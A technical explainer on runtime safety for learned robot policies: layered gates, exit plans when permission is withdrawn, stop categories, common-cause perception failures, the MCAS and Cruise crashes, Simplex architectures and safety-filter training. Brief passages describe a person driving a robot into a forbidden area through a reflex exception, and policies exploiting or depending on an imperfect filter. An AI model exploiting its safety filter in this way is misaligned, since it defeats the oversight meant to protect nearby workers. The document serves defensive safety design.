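Braking does not always help. Suppose the warehouse robot is standing in aisle 3 when a forklift reverses towards it at 1.0 m/s from 3 m away. The forklift will reach it in 3 s. The only free space is the open doorway of the cold store, where robots are not allowed. If the robot has to move 1.5 m sideways and can do so at 0.6 m/s, it will be out of the way in 2.75 s, including its usual delay.

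If the reflex layer may never move the robot into a forbidden area, the forklift hits the robot. This may be acceptable if the robot is empty, because the damage is mostly to equipment, but if it is carrying a raised 900 kg pallet, the load could fall on someone. The site can make such cases rarer by not letting the robot wait where the only way out is through a forbidden area, though this leaves fewer places to wait.

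If the reflex layer may move a robot through the doorway whenever it detects a danger, the decision layer can no longer guarantee that robots stay out. A person could also use this exception to get the robot inside without giving it an order. If the robot retreats 0.3 m whenever someone steps towards it, five steps would drive it through the doorway. A learned policy could cause the same thing by accident if it repeatedly steered close to obstacles on the side opposite the doorway.

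The harm the dodge could do also depends on the reason for the closure. A robot in the doorway does little harm if the compressor has failed, but if a repair crew is kneeling on the floor inside, the dodge could injure someone to save a machine. The reflex layer has no record of the reason and no time to look it up.

The decision layer can settle whether the robot may dodge into the doorway before it enters the aisle. In Chepuri and Srivastava's design, a mission can include alternatives, such as either of two approved corridors, and the planner cannot add others after someone has signed it. The permission for aisle 3 could likewise allow the robot to go up to 1 m into the doorway, once per job and only to avoid a vehicle. The decision layer would withdraw this exception when a repair crew signs in. After a dodge, the robot would stop, report what happened and wait for permission to leave.

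With this arrangement, the reflex layer moves the robot only under a permission that already exists. The arrangement also meets the two-gate argument's condition that the fallback must always be permitted. Some emergencies will still be unforeseen, and for those, refusing to enter is the safer default wherever people may be inside.

### Withdrawing permission while the robot holds a load

Suppose the inspectors impose their new hold at 14:08 instead, when the robot is already carrying pallet 14 along aisle 3 at 0.6 m/s. If the robot checks the records every 0.5 s, it may travel up to 0.3 m before the withdrawal reaches it. It then rolls 0.15 m before the brakes act and another 0.15 m while braking at 1.2 m/s², the deceleration available with a heavy load. In total, it may travel up to 0.6 m after the hold is imposed, and it stops with 900 kg on a raised fork and the stock-taker working nearby.

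It cannot stay there, but anything it does next requires moving, which the hold seems to forbid. Lowering the pallet on the spot would block the aisle, and returning it to bay C would mean carrying goods that it no longer has permission to carry.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers should define approved exit states in advance, because stopping a physical action halfway can create a new risk. Withdrawn permission also differs from a fault, since the robot may be working perfectly. Some factories already have suitable exits in their machine-control standards and safety functions, but Gill-Lakhowal advises checking that these cover every case.

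For the warehouse robot, the original permission could contain an exit for each stage of the job:

| Stage when permission ends | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| Driving to bay C | Stop, then return to the charging point |
| Fork under the pallet, not yet lifting | Back out |
| Lifting | Lower the pallet and back out |
| Carrying | Drive to the nearest marked set-down place at 0.3 m/s and lower the pallet |
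| At the dock | Lower the pallet and tell staff not to load it |

If the nearest set-down place is 3 m away, the exit takes about 10 s plus the time to lower the fork. During that time, the robot must not do anything else with the pallet. The right exit also depends on why the permission ended. An inspector's hold leaves time for a short drive. If site staff discover that the dispatcher's password was stolen, they may prefer the robot to set the pallet down on the spot, in case the route is part of the attack. If a person is in danger, the reflex layer should brake first, regardless of the exit plan.

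Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing by withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the plan. This needs many trials. If one dangerous stage lasts 2 s in a 90 s job, 100 random withdrawals have about an 11% chance of all missing it. Engineers should also withdraw permission deliberately at each transition, such as when the fork first takes the weight. They should record how long the withdrawal took to reach the motors and who approved the exit.

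### Stop categories

The exit plan ends with the robot at rest. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | What happens to the power | Warehouse robot | Walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | Spring-loaded brakes stop the wheels | Falls |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then cut | Brakes under control, then switches off | Must kneel or sit before the power goes |
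| 2 | Stays on after the machine has stopped | Stands still with its motors holding | Keeps balancing on the spot |

A category 0 stop is attractive for a machine bolted to the floor because it is simple. A relay cuts power to the motors, and no software can keep them running. But Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics, which sells safety controls for robots, explains in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that a walking humanoid without power can neither catch itself nor lower itself under control. Its fall may therefore be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

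A falling humanoid can be roughly modelled as a uniform rod 1.7 m tall that topples around its foot. The top of the rod hits the floor at about 7 m/s, almost six times the warehouse robot's full speed, and the rod can strike anyone within 1.7 m in any direction. Bending the knees would change the result, but a 0.5 m margin would clearly be too small.

Stop categories 1 and 2 avoid a sudden fall only if the balance controller keeps working during the emergency. On a robot like Figure's, that controller is a trained network, so replacing it could make the stop unsafe. To keep the safety argument independent of the learned policy, engineers would need a separately verified way for the robot to kneel or sit from any posture it can get into, including mid-step while carrying a box. Without one, the site has to keep people out of the robot's reach.

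### How humanoid makers limit falls

Manufacturers have chosen different approaches to safe stopping, according to a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026 carried by Mint. Neura Robotics says that if, for example, a knee joint stops responding, its 80 kg two-legged 4NE1 first tries to recover its balance and, if it cannot, collapses onto itself. This should reduce the area where it can hit someone, but the description comes from the company's founder, without test results.

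Dexmate puts its robots on wheels, with the battery and electronics low in the base, so they should stay upright when someone cuts the power, though they can't use stairs. Agility's two-legged robots work inside a Plexiglas enclosure at a car-parts factory, where a falling robot should not reach anyone. Makers told the newspaper that they knew of nobody whom a humanoid had killed or seriously hurt. This is weak evidence of safety, because the robots are only starting to enter workplaces.

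Agility is also the first company to adopt parts of Halos for Robotics, a set of safety hardware and software that NVIDIA (2026) announced on 22 June. The Halos computer, IGX Thor, has a "safety island" with its own power, clocks and connections, physically isolated from the processors that run the AI. According to NVIDIA's technical description, one version of the software also divides the main computer into two virtual machines, one for AI and one for safety-critical functions. This addresses the earlier problem of a new network taking computing time from the gate, though the virtual machines still share a chip.

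Halos can also use cameras mounted around the workplace, which may detect a person whom the robot's own cameras miss. According to Wataru Nakamura's report *フィジカルAIの次の焦点は「安全」へ* (2026), the system can slow or stop the robot, and returns it to a safe state if poor lighting or a blocked camera makes perception unreliable. For a humanoid, someone still has to define that state and show that the robot can reach it. Agility is using the NVIDIA components to detect people, but this does not by itself solve the problem of the robot falling.

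### ISO 25785-1 and related standards

The international standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, is not finished. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means the committee had begun consulting its members on the text. Carole Franklin of the US trade association A3 told ZDNet Korea that ISO approved the project in May 2025 with a 36-month schedule. On that schedule, the standard should be published in about May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. The draft covers any industrial mobile robot, legged or wheeled, that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It has no separate category for two-legged robots because the industry could not easily agree on what counts as a humanoid.

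The standard covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out robots in homes, robots that a person steers entirely by remote control, and hazards from loads such as molten metal or acid. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and a later Part 2 will cover integrating it into a particular application. The published scope does not mention authorisation, so a robot could presumably meet the standard and still deliver a pallet that is on hold.

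Other standards cover parts of the gap. ISO 13482 applies to service robots, including some in homes. For the warehouse robot, which stays upright without power, the United States now has ANSI/A3 R15.08-3-2026. According to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026), it sets out what companies must do to operate industrial mobile robots safely from day to day. The Russian-language report *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) describes an international standard for testing how well legged robots move on stairs, slopes and obstacles. A good score would show that a robot seldom stumbles, but not whether a person beside it would be safe if the power failed.

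## What happens when the layers share a wrong picture of the world

A recent measurement can still be wrong, and one wrong measurement can reach every layer at once. If the robot's state estimate leaves out an obstacle, the learned policy steers towards it, the reflex layer does not brake, and the decision layer may permit the movement.

### One fault, three failures

To prevent a collision with someone standing in aisle 3, the learned policy could steer round the person, the reflex layer could brake, or the decision layer could refuse entry to the occupied aisle. If each layer independently misses 1% of such hazards, all three miss the same one with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A warehouse with 100 such encounters a day could expect all three layers to miss the same hazard about once every 27 years.

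Now suppose all three layers take the person's position from the same state estimate, and a perception fault deletes the person from it once in 1,000 encounters. The probability of a complete failure rises to about 0.001001, and the same warehouse could expect one every ten days. Engineers call a failure of several layers from one shared fault a *common-cause failure*. Improving every layer from a 1% error rate to 0.1% would hardly help, because the layers' independent errors contribute only 0.000001 to the total. Halving the rate of perception faults would almost halve the probability of a complete failure.

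### A blocked aisle on an old map

In a *silent failure*, every layer approves an action that is wrong for the true state, and the robot continues as normal. Or's definition also includes actions the system approves on evidence too weak to justify them, so a robot that drives blindly into an aisle has failed even if the aisle turns out to be empty.

Suppose someone leaves an empty pallet across aisle 3 at 13:50, just past a corner, and the site's map dates from noon. The robot then gets permission to use the aisle:

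1. The decision layer looks up the aisle on the map, finds it open and unoccupied, and grants the request.
2. The learned policy's cameras cannot see past the shelving, so it proposes 1.2 m/s.
3. The reflex layer's distance sensor cannot see past the shelving either. It fills the gap from the map, calculates 6 m of clear floor, and passes the command.

As the robot rounds the corner, the sensor detects the pallet 0.6 m away. The robot rolls 0.3 m before the brakes act, then hits the pallet at about 0.7 m/s. Until the collision, the log records no sensor faults or rule violations.

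In Or's version of this case, a check for harmful instructions also passes, because fetching a pallet is harmless. He says the missing step is a check on whether the state estimate is reliable enough for the proposed action. The warehouse robot could record when a sensor last observed each patch of floor, and treat any patch not observed in the last two seconds as occupied. With only 0.6 m of floor visible at the corner, it would have to slow to 0.29 m/s, about a quarter of its normal speed, to keep its 0.5 m margin. It would have to slow down like this at every blind corner, even when nothing is around it.

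### The limit on what a gate can distinguish

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* proves a limit on how well any gate can work out from the available readings whether the aisle is clear, so a better gate may not avoid this slowdown. Under the separation theorem, an operator can replace the learned policy if the gate's error rate is low. The limit shows when such a gate must also refuse many safe actions.

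Take two possible states, "clear" and "blocked", and one action, entering the aisle at 1.2 m/s. The action is safe only in the clear state. Three quantities describe the gate and its sensors:

- *ᾱ* is the highest acceptable probability that the gate certifies an unsafe action when the aisle is blocked.
- *β* is the highest acceptable probability that it refuses the action when the aisle is clear.
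- *δ* measures how well the readings distinguish the two states. Suppose a dim ceiling camera triggers an alarm in 40% of blocked cases and 10% of clear ones, a difference of 0.3. *δ* is the largest such difference that any rule could achieve using all the available readings. It is 0 if the readings look the same in both states and 1 if they always reveal which is true.

The result is

*ᾱ* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

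The proof starts in the blocked state, where certifying the action is an error, so the gate does so with probability at most *ᾱ*. The gate's decision depends only on the readings and perhaps some random numbers of its own, so moving to the clear state can raise that probability by at most *δ*, to at most *ᾱ* + *δ*. But the gate has to certify the action in the clear state with probability at least 1 − *β*. So 1 − *β* ≤ *ᾱ* + *δ*, which rearranges to the result.

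With *δ* = 0.3 and a risk limit of 1%, *β* is at least 1 − 0.01 − 0.3 = 0.69, so the gate must refuse full-speed entry at least 69% of the time when the aisle is clear. Raising the risk limit to 5% would reduce this minimum only to 65%. The proof makes no assumption about how the gate decides, so the bound also applies to a trained network or a panel of language models.

More readings can help. To refuse no more than 10% of the time at the same 1% risk, the gate needs *δ* to be at least 0.89. For a linear sensor with independent, normally distributed noise, the preprint shows that *δ* after *T* readings is at most √*T*/2 times the difference between the two states, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If that difference is 0.1, the gate needs at least 317 readings, which take about 16 s at 20 readings a second. If the shelving completely hides the pallet, the difference is zero and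 more readings don't help.

### Acting without knowing which state is true

Despite this result, a robot can operate safely with incomplete information. The preprint gives three ways to do so, and the warehouse could use any of them at the corner.

Engineers can exclude the dangerous state by design. If barriers make it impossible to leave anything on the floor near the corner, the gate no longer has to detect a pallet there. The chance that someone removes a barrier then becomes part of the design risk *η*.

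The robot can also choose an action that is safe in both states, such as approaching at 0.29 m/s. It then doesn't have to determine which state is the real one before moving, and the sensor will detect more of the aisle as the robot advances.

If no proposed action is safe in both states, the fallback takes over. For the warehouse robot, this means stopping and asking someone to look. The fallback must also be safe in both states. These options cover every case only if the operator insists on safety in the worst case. An operator could instead accept a limited risk.

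### Boeing's MCAS and the value of a second sensor

All of this assumes that the gate estimates its own uncertainty realistically. A faulty sensor can give a precise reading that is completely wrong, as happened on Boeing's 737 MAX. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, appeared too high.

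Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators' final report, which found that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, making it vulnerable to that sensor's errors. According to Bellamy (2019), the sensor was misaligned, and the investigators also criticised the system's design, the oversight of its certification, and pilot training and reporting. One of the nine contributing factors they listed was that Boeing had made incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond to the system (Arkansas Online, 2019). The pilots were supposed to be an independent protection against the system's mistakes. Similar problems were blamed for the Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157 people in March 2019.

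MCAS resembled a reflex layer because it could move the aircraft without the pilot's approval. When it received a false reading, its protective action became the hazard. Boeing said after the report that the redesigned system would compare readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, according to World of Aviation.

Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is right, so the system also needs a safe response to disagreement. Suppose each sensor fails once in 1,000 trips. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same trip only once in a million, but the two disagree about once in 500. A warehouse robot that stops whenever its sensors disagree would therefore make about one extra stop every 500 trips, which is probably worth it for the added safety.

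The sensors also have to fail for different reasons. A second camera beside the first would be blocked by the same shelving, and two copies of one neural network would make the same mistake on the same image. A ceiling camera past the corner would provide information that no sensor on the robot can, but it too could fail if it relied on the same outdated map.

### Perception Simplex: checking only whether something is there

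An independent check can be much simpler than the perception system it protects. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control that had public investigation reports. In each, the software failed to detect an obstacle or ignored it. They therefore built a safety layer that detects whether an obstacle exists and how far away it is without identifying it, since a car can avoid a collision without knowing whether the obstacle is a lorry or a wall.

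The safety layer uses *lidar*, which measures distances with laser beams. Its algorithm, Depth Clustering, compares the points where vertically neighbouring beams land. On level ground, the line between two such points is almost flat, while on the back of a car it is almost vertical. If the slope changes by more than 10°, the algorithm marks an obstacle. Because this is plain geometry, Bansal and colleagues could prove that it detects every obstacle whose height *y* at distance *x* satisfies

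*y* ≥ *ax* + *b*

where *a* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. The beams spread out with distance, so an obstacle has to be taller to be certain of detection further away.

This gives a speed limit. The car must be able to stop within the distance *D* at which detection is certain, less a safety margin. With deceleration *a*ᵦ and delay *L*, the highest safe speed is

*v* = √((*a*ᵦ*L*)² + 2*a*ᵦ*D*) − *a*ᵦ*L*

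This is the earlier stopping-distance formula solved for speed. In the simulated car, a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 s gave a speed limit of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. Those figures imply a *D* of about 21 m, which is shorter than the lidar's 100 m range because the proof had to cover obstacles only 0.75 m high.

While the car drives, the safety layer compares the obstacles it has detected with those the neural network has found. If the network has missed one that the car could hit, the safety layer brakes.

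Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of the 98,224 labelled objects, 7,565 posed a collision risk and were far enough away for the main lidar. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of these as detected and 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand, attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the detector splitting one vehicle into two boxes, and concluded that it had missed nothing. If the 7,565 cases were independent, zero misses would show with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below about one in 2,500. They are not independent, because the same object appears in many consecutive frames, so the evidence is weaker than that.

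In 2,400 simulations with a stationary vehicle in the road, a car whose network missed the vehicle did as well below the speed limit as one that braked immediately. Above the limit, it crashed more often than the car that braked immediately.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and it holds only if the laser beams return to the sensor. The researchers estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In haze, the simulated car's lidar would have a range of 10 m, which would limit the car to about 12 m/s. In dense fog, the range would be 1 m, shorter than the 3.9 m at which the lowest beam reaches the ground, so the guarantee would no longer hold. The car also needs additional sensors mounted lower down to detect objects too close for the lidar.

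### Synergistic Simplex: letting the safety layer use learned information

Perception Simplex can stop the car for a vehicle parked harmlessly in the next lane, because its safety layer has no information about lanes. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let the safety layer use the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane.

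Using a learned output this way could reintroduce the common-cause failure that the safety layer was meant to remove. The researchers therefore draw a graph of which functions send information to which others. They prove that the safety layer may use a function's output if that function neither sends information to the obstacle detector nor receives information from it. The layer may not use the output of an image-processing step that feeds the detector, because one fault there could disable both the detector and the layer that checks it.

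Each design was tested in ten simulated runs with an obstacle in the neighbouring lane. The car completed the route in one run with Perception Simplex and in seven with Synergistic Simplex, and it never collided with either. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all ten runs with the network alone but stopped in time with both safety designs.

The safety layer can also alert the planner to a missed obstacle before braking becomes necessary, so that the planner can find a way round. In a test with another simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs this way. This partly solves the problem with Agarwal's filter, where the policy kept pushing towards a hazard because it received no feedback.

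The proof guarantees safety when the obstacle detector fails but lane detection works. If both fail, Synergistic Simplex can be more dangerous than its predecessor, Perception Simplex, because the car may misjudge which lane an obstacle is in and only release the throttle. If every fault had a 50% chance of spreading to each function that depends on it, the probability of an unsafe outcome would be 50% with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 75% with no safety layer.

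Such double failures may be more common than the word "independent" suggests. In the main test, one neural network detected both the obstacles and the lane boundaries from the same camera and lidar data. Neither output feeds the other, so they meet the definition of independent, but low sun on the camera could corrupt both. The researchers assume that no sensor fails and that lane detection is correct in the scenarios they tested. A designer using this method should also check for shared inputs.

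### Filters that allow for perception errors

Sometimes a neural network is the only practical source of the state estimate. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) combines such a network with a safety filter that allows for its errors. At each step, verification software calculates how far the estimate could move if noise or an attacker altered the sensor readings within a given limit. The filter then uses a form of backward reachability analysis to adjust the command so that it is safe for every estimate in that range.

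Rober and colleagues report theoretical and numerical results in which the filter protects systems from attacks that would otherwise break their safety constraints. However, the guarantee depends on the assumed size of the disturbance, and a small change to the pixels is a different problem from a pallet missing from the picture. Verification is also hard to scale because, as Bansal and colleagues note, checking even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, so the computing time can grow extremely fast with the network's size. The inequality *ᾱ* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1 also still applies, so a filter that guards against ambiguous readings must refuse some safe actions.

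### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. The main account is a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs a timeline from both.

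A human driver in the next lane hit the woman first, at about 35 km/h, and threw her into the taxi's path. She landed 0.78 s before the taxi reached her. The taxi could have avoided her only by starting to brake as she landed, but it sent the braking command 0.53 s after she landed and hit her at about 30 km/h. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision either. Koopman objects that the taxi had information about the danger earlier. Almost five seconds before the impact, its predictions showed the other car and the pedestrian on paths that could cross, but the software did not account for a possible collision between them.

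The taxi came to a standstill 1.78 s after the impact, with the woman underneath. Its software then made two mistakes about the state:

- It classified the impact as a side collision, because it had the wrong position for the pedestrian. For a side collision, the programmed response was to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.
- It did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, because the map had the lane's edge wrong.

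The taxi would apparently have stayed still if either piece of information had been correct. Instead, it moved off after about a twentieth of a second and dragged the woman about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Koopman adds that the car's own body hid much of the area from its lidar. Perception Simplex leaves the same close-range gap for extra sensors to cover. The taxi was already moving when the remote assistants connected.

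Pulling over was the taxi's fallback, intended to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. But the fallback relied on the same wrong picture as the rest of the system, so it added to the harm. The taxi finally stopped because wheel-speed sensors showed that its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, a measurement that did not depend on detecting a person. According to Koopman, the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 m.

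Exponent found no failed hardware or software, as Koopman points out, so a monitor that checked only for broken components would not have detected a problem. He argues that the taxi should have needed approval from a remote assistant before moving again, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian who was probably hit and then disappeared from its records. Waiting might have blocked a lane for a few minutes, but it would have been the better choice whether the taxi had been scraped along its side or had a person under it.

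## What separation costs, and the case for integration

A driverless taxi that waits for approval blocks a lane, and a warehouse robot that slows at every blind corner delivers fewer pallets. Some of this lost performance comes from caution and would occur in any safe robot. Separation reduces performance further because one component proposes movements and another, which engineers built independently, corrects them.

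### Margins that add up

Suppose aisle 3 is 3.0 m wide and a trolley 0.8 m wide stands against the shelving, leaving 2.2 m. The warehouse robot is 0.8 m wide and keeps 0.5 m clear on each side, so it needs 1.8 m and can pass. Then the perception team adds 0.15 m per side for sensor error, and the site's rules add 0.2 m per side wherever people walk. The robot now needs 2.5 m and has to stop, although each margin is reasonable on its own and nobody intended to close the aisle.

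Kim and colleagues warn that caution accumulates in this way when every module applies its own strictest criterion. They suggest that the decision gate approve a plan on condition that the action gate can keep the required distance, and reject the plan only if the action gate reports that it can't.

A single filter can also be too strict. With *α* = 1.0, the barrier filter starts to slow the robot 1.7 m from a parked trolley, although the robot could safely hold full speed until 1.25 m. The filtered robot takes roughly 2.5 s to get from 1.7 m to 0.6 m, while one that brakes at the last safe moment takes about 1.0 s. Over 1,000 such approaches a day, the filter adds about 24 minutes.

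*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering need not reduce performance in the long run. The theorem assumes a *perfect* filter, which always returns a safe action and never changes an action that was already safe. Any safe policy behaves the same with or without such a filter, so the best filtered policy is at least as good as the best safe one. It can't be better, because every action it executes is also safe.

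The warehouse filter fails the second condition because it reduces 1.2 m/s to 1.0 m/s at 1.5 m from the trolley, where 1.2 m/s is still safe. Perfect filters are hard to compute. Oh and colleagues note that the standard grid method does not scale beyond six continuous quantities. The theorem also assumes that the policy was trained with the filter active, which is seldom true of a VLA trained on recordings of people.

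### Chattering

Near the edge of the safe set, a small fluctuation in the measurements can switch a safety constraint on and off repeatedly. This *chattering* makes the motion jerky and wears out the actuators, according to Jäger and colleagues. If the warehouse robot's distance reading wavers by 2 cm around the switching point, a simple switch could alternate between driving and braking ten times a second with a pallet on the fork.

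In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured chattering on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. They set the position limits 5% inside the course, so the drone could not follow it exactly without breaking them. When they added a filter to a policy trained without one, the commands changed at an average rate of 16.4 on their scale. Training with the filter and a moderate penalty for each correction reduced this to 7.5. Training without the filter but with a heavy penalty for breaking the limits reduced it to 3.2, so the penalty alone can produce much of the improvement.

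### Deadlock in front of a trolley

Suppose the trolley stands directly between the robot and its goal, and the robot has crept up to 0.5 m from it.

1. The policy proposes 0.4 m/s straight ahead. The filter's speed cap at 0.5 m is zero, so the robot stays where it is.
2. The camera images and wheel readings have not changed, so the policy proposes 0.4 m/s straight ahead again, and the filter again reduces it to zero.

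Every later period repeats the second step. The robot is safe, but it never delivers the pallet.

A robot blocked by a trolley may eventually get free because of the noise in its flow-matching policy. If one action chunk in 50 steers left and the robot starts a new chunk every 0.5 s, the first left turn comes after 25 s on average. The next chunk may then steer the robot straight back towards the trolley.

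If the robot reverses 0.3 m to end a standstill that has lasted two seconds, the policy may drive it forward again from 0.8 m away, and the robot will shuttle between the two positions. In *The Irrational Machine*, a single-author preprint, Howard (2025) describes such loops in a grid world and proposes detecting them from a short record of recent positions and adding a small penalty for undoing the last move.

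A barrier filter can deadlock a robot that is able to slide sideways. When the proposed command points straight at a flat obstacle, the nearest admissible command is to stand still, because adding sideways motion would take the command further from the proposal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) calls these resting points *undesired equilibria* and calculates two of them for a simple vehicle that can move in any direction on a plane. When a bounded, connected safe set in this kind of system has two undesired equilibria, one of them is stable, so a vehicle nudged away from it drifts back. Since a random nudge may not free the vehicle, the reflex layer should report a long standstill to a planner that can choose another route.

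### States the policy never saw

A filter that steers the robot clear of an obstacle may leave it somewhere that no demonstration covered. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulation on three standard arm tasks, with a ball moving across the table. The policy had learned from 200 demonstrations per task, none recorded with a filter.

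| Safety method | Average task success |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| Control barrier function | 4% |
| Braking along the path, one action at a time | 41–44% |
| Braking along the path, whole chunk | 69–72% |

The two braking methods slow or stop the arm but keep it on the path that the policy intended. This works only if the arm's speed is not one of the policy's inputs, because otherwise slowing the arm would give the policy unfamiliar input. The higher figure in each range comes from a rule that allows contact with a person if the arm's energy is below the threshold for pain and injury, and the lower figure comes from a rule that requires the arm to stop before any contact.

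The barrier filter's 4% is probably not typical. Agarwal's barrier filter barely changed how often π0.5 completed its tasks, so a filter's effect must depend heavily on the task, the hazard and the tuning.

Braking along the path also fails if the obstacle never moves. The warehouse robot would stop behind the parked trolley and wait for someone to move it. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, a preprint that shares two authors with the braking study, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) therefore let the filter push the arm off its path and changed the demonstrations instead. They recorded the same number of demonstrations, but some followed curved paths or paths offset to the left or right. The policy then has examples of finishing the task from places where a filter might leave the arm.

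The supporting proof compares the distribution of states in the demonstrations with the distribution of states the robot visits under the filter. Suppose the distance between them is 1.0 for ordinary demonstrations and 0.6 for varied ones. For an equal mix of the two, the distance is at most 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The proof treats the states visited under the filter as fixed, although a retrained policy would visit different ones. Demonstrations closer to those states also do not guarantee success.

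In tests of two VLAs on a real arm, the share of runs that finished the task without a safety violation rose from 0% to as much as 90%. Varied demonstrations suit an operator who expects to change the filter, because recording them doesn't require running the policy or the filter.

### Training with the filter active

In reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from rewards, engineers can leave the filter on during training. The filter's corrections then become part of the environment the policy learns from, so it can learn to avoid proposing actions that the filter would correct. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared the two approaches on their simulated drone, where the maximum score was 250.

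| How the policy learned | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violations penalised | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, corrections penalised lightly | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, corrections penalised moderately | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, corrections penalised heavily | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

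Violations during training fell sharply with the filter, which matters most to anyone training on a real machine. Final scores improved only a little, and the gap between the best policies is well within the variation between runs. In five flights each on a real drone, the best policy trained with the filter scored 316.1 out of 375, compared with 263.5 for ordinary training and 311.7 for ordinary training with a penalty.

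Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, found a much larger effect in a contest between two simulated four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach the other's line, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a second version, one robot attacks and the other defends. Some of the competing policies were trained without a filter and used one only in the matches.

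| Policy | Wins, equal roles | Safe matches, equal roles | Wins, attack and defence | Safe matches, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in training and matches | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Training runs ended at each violation, no filter | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Same training, filter in matches only | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Violations penalised, no filter | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
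| Same training, filter in matches only | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |

When the robots had equal roles, adding the filter late made them safer but hardly changed how often they won. In the attack-and-defence game, it lowered one policy's win rate by 22 percentage points without making it any safer. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter constantly interrupted them. The filter is itself a trained network and does not guarantee safety, since a robot still broke a safety limit in one match in ten.

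Training with a safety mechanism can also make new strategies possible. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a policy chooses both its next command and how long to wait before issuing another. It needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per run without a runtime-assurance shield as with one.

### Dependence on the filter

The drone scores also show the danger of training with a filter. Two of the three policies trained this way became almost useless without it, because they had learned to rely on it for part of the flying. The heavily penalised policy kept its score without the filter but, like every other policy, broke the limits.

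Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested 880 trained policies for the same problem. In a simulated two-dimensional spacecraft docking task, policies trained with runtime assurance succeeded in 92% of attempts with it and 34% without it. When training penalised each intervention, the success rates were closer, at 73% with it and 46% without it. In a three-dimensional version, the penalised policies did equally well with or without it. Whether a policy became dependent on runtime assurance varied with the random numbers used in training, so engineers have to test each policy.

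The policy's dependence on the filter need not be dangerous if the filter is always on. The warehouse robot should stop when its reflex layer fails, regardless of what its policy could do alone. Dependence becomes a hazard when someone bypasses the filter, for example with a service mode that sends the policy's commands straight to the motors.

Reinforcement learning with an imperfect filter carries the same risk as fine-tuning on admitted proposals. The policy may learn to exploit the filter's mistakes, especially if doing so is rewarded.

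### The argument for modular guardrails

Kim and colleagues argue that robots built on large pretrained models need guardrails with both external and internal modularity. *External modularity* separates the guardrail from the model it checks. The two should not share parameters or training objectives, and should share as little training data as possible, so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes. *Internal modularity* divides the guardrail into parts with separate responsibilities, such as checking a plan's meaning and limiting the robot's motion, so that engineers can test or replace one part without retraining the rest.

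The main argument for a separate gate is that relying on safety training leaves nothing to stop an action when the model makes a mistake. A gate that nobody can bypass can still stop it. A site can also change a rule in the gate immediately, without waiting for a new version of the model.

Independence is hard to achieve when the guardrail also uses a large model, because models from different companies may share training data and evaluation methods. When the decision gate is slow, the action gate also has to behave more cautiously until the decision arrives.

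### The case for integration

Supporters of integration want to train safety into the model itself. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Maini and colleagues to make safety a primary objective from pretraining onwards. Huang and colleagues describe SafeVLA, which generates unsafe situations and trains a VLA on them by reinforcement learning.

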